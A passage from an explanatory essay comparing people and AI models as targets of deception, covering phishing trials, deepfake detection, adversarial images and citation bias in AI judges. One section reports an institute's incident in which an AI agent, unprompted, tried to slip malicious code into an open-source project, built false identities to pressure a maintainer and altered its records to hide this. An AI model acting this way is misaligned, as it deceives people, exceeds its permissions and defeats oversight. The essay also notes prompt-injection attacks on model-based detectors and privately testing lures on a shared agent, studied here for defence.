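The employee looked for confirmation, but in a meeting that the fraudsters had set up, so he would have seen the same faces whether or not the request was genuine. Seeing several colleagues was no better evidence than seeing one, because anyone who could fake one could fake the rest. He could have checked the request at any point by calling the financial officer or head office on a number from the company's directory, but he did so only after the money had gone. A rule requiring a second person to approve large transfers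 using independent information would have made the decision less dependent on his judgment.

Most impersonation fraud is less elaborate. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $2.8 billion in losses that year from business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked or imitation email account to request payments. The two totals may overlap, and neither shows how often AI was involved. Both probably understate losses, because many victims never report a fraud.

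### What phishing training achieves

Companies often respond to such losses by training staff with simulated phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In 2025, Ho and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. It covered more than 19,500 employees over eight months and ten simulated campaigns. Trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

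The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about updating an email password, but around 30% fell for one about a change in holiday policy. A company can therefore make its training look successful by sending an email that is easier to spot the second time. Many employees also closed the training lesson almost immediately. Those who completed an interactive version did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

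In an earlier trial, reported in 2022, Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who were offered such a lesson after clicking became more likely to fall for later phishing emails, possibly because they felt the company was protecting them. A button for reporting suspicious emails worked better. Enough employees used it quickly and accurately for the company to detect new campaigns, which could protect others who would have clicked.

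In these trials, the recipient could usually have checked the sender's address or the link's domain, but this requires attention every time from people who handle many emails a day. A security key checks the domain automatically. It works only on the website domain where the user registered it, so an employee who is fooled by a fake login page still can't use the key there. This protects the login but doesn't stop the employee from sending a file or a payment to an impostor.

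### The maintainer who refused

The impostors people face may also be AI agents. *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which the institute gave agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge and open internet access. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

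The maintainer refused. The available check was examining the code, which worked without anyone having to find out who was behind the accounts. The Arup employee had no equivalent check, because nothing in a payment order shows whether the payment is legitimate. A member of the public who suspected the code sensibly opened it only in an isolated environment.

SC Media quotes a security executive who says the agent was stopped only because an alert AISI researcher noticed it. According to AISI, the maintainer rejected the code, and separately the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, which led staff to shut down the tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the institute declined its interview requests, so the details come mainly from the institute's own report.

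The case doesn't show how often such an attempt would fail. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them by this agent, and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block misuse. It is also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

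Reviewing the code is also less reliable against a patient impostor. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the compression software XZ Utils for more than two years before a backdoor was discovered in it in March 2024. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were false, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and could publish new versions. Part of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins on his system had become about half a second slower, not by checking anyone's identity.

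## People and machines facing the same deception

In the AISI case, a human maintainer rejected an AI agent's malicious code. That doesn't show whether a model reviewing the same code would have accepted it. To find out whether people or machines are easier to fool, researchers have to test both on the same deception.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and detectors can be compared fairly only if both get the same material and the same question. If a detector scores higher on one collection of pictures than people do on another, its pictures may just have been easier.

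Comparing people with machines also requires tests with the same share of fakes. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models can reach 95% accuracy. The published error rates for its test across languages imply that only about 1 email in 20 was phishing, so a program that accepted every email would also have scored about 95%.

A fair comparison also requires equal time and stakes. Someone who sees a picture for a tenth of a second is at a disadvantage to a program that processes every pixel, and a volunteer may be less careful than a clerk who could lose their job. Equal stakes are the hardest to arrange, because a model has no job to lose. None of the studies below meets all these conditions, but some come close.

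### Fake portraits

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing people and machines on the same deception. It used 70 photographs of real people and two imitations of each, one by ChatGPT and one by Google's Imagen 3. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had each judged whether 20 of these portraits were real, and half of them were. Nineteen models then answered the same question about 198 of the portraits, after seeing the same four labelled practice examples as the adults. The researchers weighted the models' scores as if half the pictures were real, to match the mix the adults saw.

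Neither side had a time limit or anything at stake, but the adults were unpaid volunteers, mostly using phones, who saw slightly shrunken pictures and couldn't zoom in.

The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their twenties (88.5%). Four weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Accuracy fell to 65.9% for people in their sixties, so whether a model beats people depends on their age. The last column of the table is calculated for a website where 1% of portraits are fake.

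| Judge | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Photographs called fake | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 87.1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 100% | 22.7% | 4% |
| Adults of all ages | 85.2% | 84.7% | 14.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5 was actually better than GPT-5.6 Sol at telling the two kinds of picture apart, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.41 against 3.13. It lost accuracy because it leaned towards answering "fake". The usual measure of such a leaning is the criterion:

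c = −(z(share of fakes called fake) + z(share of photographs called fake)) / 2

The z is defined as in the formula for d′. A c of 0 means no bias towards either answer, and a negative c means a bias towards "fake". The models' values of c ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, while those for every adult age group were close to 0.

Kim and colleagues count this balance as a human strength. But the human figures are averages over many people, some of whom may lean strongly one way or the other, whereas each model is a single judge. Being even-handed isn't always best, either. Where fakes are rare, leaning towards "real" prevents many false alarms, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol does so much better than people in the last column. (It wrongly flagged only one photograph out of 66, so the 37% is a rough figure.)

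The models' answers also varied between runs. Over six runs with different practice examples, they changed their answer at least once for 25.7% of the pictures on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped to 84.5% in one run. Some of this variation was random, since GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers even when the prompt stayed the same. The adults took the test only once, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

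The pictures, and data identifying the fakes, were public before the models were tested. Some models may therefore have been trained on the answers, which would exaggerate their lead.

### Fake videos and the advantage of a crowd

Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, seem to have found the opposite. They showed the same silent five-second clips to 271 people and ten deepfake detectors. The people's average AUC was 0.931, and the best detector's was 0.725.

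However, the researchers averaged the human ratings for each clip before calculating the AUC. Each person rated 20 of the 320 clips, so a clip had about 17 ratings, and the 0.931 describes a panel of 17 people. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. If n judges are equally sensitive and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

d′ of the panel = d′ of one judge × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

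Suppose each person has a d′ of 1 (an AUC of 0.76) and ρ is 0.2. A panel of 17 would then have a d′ of 2.0 and an AUC of 0.92. People who are individually only slightly better than the best detector could therefore have produced the result.

The study also reports a d′ of 7.01 for people, which is not a realistic measure of their ability. The panel called almost no real clips fake, and d′ is infinite when the false alarm rate is exactly zero. The reported value therefore appears to depend mainly on the tiny number that the researchers substituted for zero.

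Still, the panel's AUC was 0.994 on clips from a generator called AniFaceDiff, while no detector scored above 0.562, which is close to chance. But the panel caught only 47.5% of the fakes from the most advanced generators.

People also did better in a test that scored them individually. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 participants each labelled 20 clips, about half of them partly faked. They averaged 75.3%, higher than any of the automated methods.

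These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues because the two studies tested different machines. Hasan and colleagues tested specialised detectors published between 2018 and 2023, which had learned from older fakes. Kim and colleagues used still portraits to test large general models from mid-2026. Nobody has yet shown that those models also beat people on video.

New generators may also be less of a problem for people than for detectors. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that faces from newer, more advanced models were not necessarily harder for people to detect. One possible reason is that people judge whether a face looks right, while a detector may have learned the traces left by particular generators.

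### The same phishing emails

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) compared people and classifiers on 146 invented workplace emails, 69 of them phishing. After a short lesson on nine warning signs, thirty people classified 82.1% of the emails correctly. The best classifier, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), scored 96.5%.

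The people and the classifier saw the same material with the same share of phishing, but they were prepared differently. The classifier learned from nine-tenths of the emails, correctly labeled, and was tested on the remaining tenth, with a different tenth held out each time. The people got no feedback on their answers. The same team had also produced all the emails with one language model, and all were about one fictional company, so a program could learn regularities that real phishing wouldn't have. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't show that classifiers are better at spotting phishing in general.

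The usual warning signs varied in how well they distinguished phishing emails from legitimate ones. Urgent language appeared in 62% of the phishing emails and 10% of the legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. The ratio was about 4 for an outside sender, but only 1.3 for a link and 1.1 for an attachment. A classifier given only the presence or absence of six such signs scored 77.4% at best, lower than the people, who could read the whole email.

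Each additional one of these signs raised people's odds of recognising a phishing email by about 46% and lowered their odds of accepting a legitimate email by about 32%. An attacker who writes calmly and appears to be a colleague would therefore be harder to detect.

The participants missed 25.3% of the phishing emails, even though they knew they were looking for phishing, had just had a lesson on it, and spent an average of about 20 seconds on each email. They were paid a fixed amount and faced no penalty for mistakes, so the result may not carry over to an office.

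In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, attacks such as prompt injection and repeated rewording succeeded against language models 10% to 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English but 30.6% in Bangla. The study's percentages could come from as few as nine phishing emails, so its detection rates are imprecise.

### Combining a person with an algorithm

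*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that people and deepfake detectors often make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. The best-known evidence that combining them can work comes from ordinary face matching. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues had people and algorithms rate how likely it was that each of the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person.

Forensic face examiners had a median AUC of 0.93, super-recognisers 0.83 and students 0.68. A 2015 algorithm did no better than the students, but the best 2017 algorithm reached 0.96. Averaging that algorithm's ratings with a single examiner's gave a median AUC of 1.0, which was better than combining two examiners' ratings.

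Everyone was given the same pairs of photographs and the same question, but examiners had three months and could use their own tools, while students had 30 seconds for each pair. Nobody in the photographs was trying to pass for anyone else, so the test measured accidental confusion instead of resistance to spoofing.

A person and an algorithm can make a good team because they probably make different errors, while two examiners with the same training may make many of the same ones. Under the formula for a panel, averaging the judgments of two equally good judges raises d′ by 41% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

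The benefit of combining human and model judgments is less certain for generated faces, because people and models have trouble with some of the same fakes. In Kim and colleagues' test, people caught 80.4% of ChatGPT's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen's, and 15 of the 19 models also did worse on ChatGPT's portraits.

### Pictures designed to fool a network

An attacker can also alter a picture specifically to mislead a neural network. The attacker calculates which small changes to the pixels would most increase the network's score for a wrong answer, then makes them. The result is called an adversarial picture.

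In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such pictures also mislead people. They designed alterations that fooled several networks at once and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes than with control pictures, which had the same alterations flipped upside down. The experiment shows that people can be vulnerable at a glance, but not that they are as vulnerable as networks, because only the people had so little time.

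In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much fainter alterations. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. But choosing the more cat-like of two pictures is a much smaller error than mistaking a vase for a cat, as a network may do.

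In a 2019 study, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine had labelled a strange picture. Given two labels, people picked the machine's label about three-quarters of the time. They could see what had misled the machine without being misled themselves. Dujmović and colleagues argued in 2020 that people and machines agreed much less with other pictures and choices of label.

These studies also give people an advantage, because the researchers calculated the alterations from the networks' internal numbers and then tried them on people. Nobody can do the same calculation for a human brain, so the tests can't show how people would do against pictures altered specifically to fool them.

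Written labels seem to affect people and CLIP differently. In 1935, Stroop asked people to name the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. They took about 74% longer than with plain patches of colour, but they could still do it. A written label on a sticky note often changes CLIP's answer. This comparison is an inference, because the tasks were different and nobody gave people and CLIP the same pictures.

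### Fake references and famous names

People and language models both evaluate written answers, and references are a sign of quality that is easy to fake. For *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues asked college students and language models to choose the better of two answers. They then added fake references to one answer and counted how often the preference moved towards it. The study's alterations, which also included factual errors and attractive formatting, affected both people and models to varying degrees.

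The students and the models judged the same answers, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons. But the two groups did not have the same time or incentives, and the models are now more than two years old.

Later tests covered only models. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added an invented citation to one of two answers and measured how often the model judging them still gave the same verdict. They also had each model judge the unchanged answers again, because a model's verdict can vary between runs.

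| Judge | Same verdict with no change | Same verdict with a fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict in 15.4% of cases with a fake citation and 14.4% of cases without one, so the citation made almost no difference. For ChatGPT, the difference was 24 percentage points. Invented books and quotations influenced the judges more than invented web addresses did.

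Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that adding references to an answer can lower its score. They added references to a model's answers, first as a list of genuine sources on the general topic, and then as citations spread through the text and chosen to suit GPT-4's answer. The judge, GPT-4o mini, lowered the scores by 49% and 48%, often calling the references unnecessary. In a separate test on another model's answers, changing an important fact lowered the score by only 13%. The judge's resistance to added references therefore doesn't mean that it checked the content carefully.

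The two results are compatible. Ye, Wang and colleagues invented a source for a particular answer, while many of the references in the other study had little to do with what the answer said. A reference probably has to look relevant to help.

More recent tests have not included people either. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models claims with and without citations. Any citation, real or fabricated, made the models more likely to hallucinate, or state false things. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the cited publication had a negligible effect.

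Labels describing who wrote an answer can sway AI judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o chose between two answers, one labeled as written by an expert and the other as written by an unknown author. It chose an answer 18 percentage points more often when that answer had the expert label than when the labels were swapped. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points. The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels.

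Prestige can strongly influence human experts. In a 2022 study, Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. Because the two had written it together, the experimenters could truthfully show either name. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's name.

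The 42-point difference is far larger than any in Howell and colleagues' audit of a model reviewer, where naming an author changed the rejection rate by 1.7 points. This doesn't show that models are fairer reviewers, because Huber and colleagues compared a Nobel laureate with an unknown author on one paper, while the audit used only invented authors, none of them famous. A fair test would give people and models the same paper with the same names.

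### Where the differences come from

It is hard to establish which cues people and machines use, because neither's explanations reliably identify them. Explanations from Kim and colleagues' models often cited overly smooth skin as a sign of a fake. In those cases, accuracy was 24.4 percentage points higher than usual on generated portraits but 77.6 points lower on real photographs. The explanation mostly followed from the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right.

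People's explanations were only slightly more useful than the models'. Of nine visual cues on a checklist, only skin texture was associated with higher accuracy, a difference of 3.8 points. Almost half the participants said they relied on intuition, an explanation none of the models gave. Changing a cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers, tests reliance on it better than asking does.

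Memory probably gives people an advantage outside the laboratory. An employee who refused a suspicious caller on Monday may recognise the same story on Tuesday. A model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones unless the operator's software stores it. Ash's failure in a new private channel illustrates the risk, but it is a single case, and none of the comparisons above tested memory across encounters.

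They also gave neither side a way to check with another source. People at work can call the supposed sender or ask a colleague, and an agent can do something similar if it has the right tools and permissions. But having a second channel doesn't mean anyone will use it, as the Arup fraud showed. No one has yet measured how often people and agents would check in the same situation.

People and models also learn differently after an attack. People can learn from a single bad experience, but they often don't find out that they were fooled, and phishing lessons have had little effect. In Hasan and colleagues' study, people who had used AI tools made fewer mistakes about fake videos, although they may have differed in other ways. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed until its developer trains a new version. The developer can then correct every copy at once, but Edelman and colleagues'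 experiments show that the correction may cover only the kind of attack in the training examples.

Perhaps the most important difference between people and machines is that copies of a model share the same weaknesses. Suppose 100 companies each have a clerk who pays a certain kind of false invoice 10% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who sends the same invoice to all of them can expect about 10 payments and will almost never get more than 20. If all 100 companies instead use the same agent, and 10% of false invoices fool it, the average is still 10 payments, but either all the companies pay a given invoice or none do.

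The attacker can also test invoices privately on the same model. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of fooling the agent, an attacker who tries 22 drafts has a 90% chance of finding one that works and can then send it to all 100 companies. The attacker can't test drafts privately on a human clerk, and failed attempts may lead the clerk to report them.

The contrast is less extreme in practice. Copies of a model can give different answers to the same input, and companies give the copies different instructions and tools. People's errors aren't independent either, since far more hospital employees fell for the email about holiday policy than for the one about passwords.

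Using agents from different suppliers may help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared many models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The effect of one rehearsed message on many companies at once is still an inference from how companies use these models, not a measured result.
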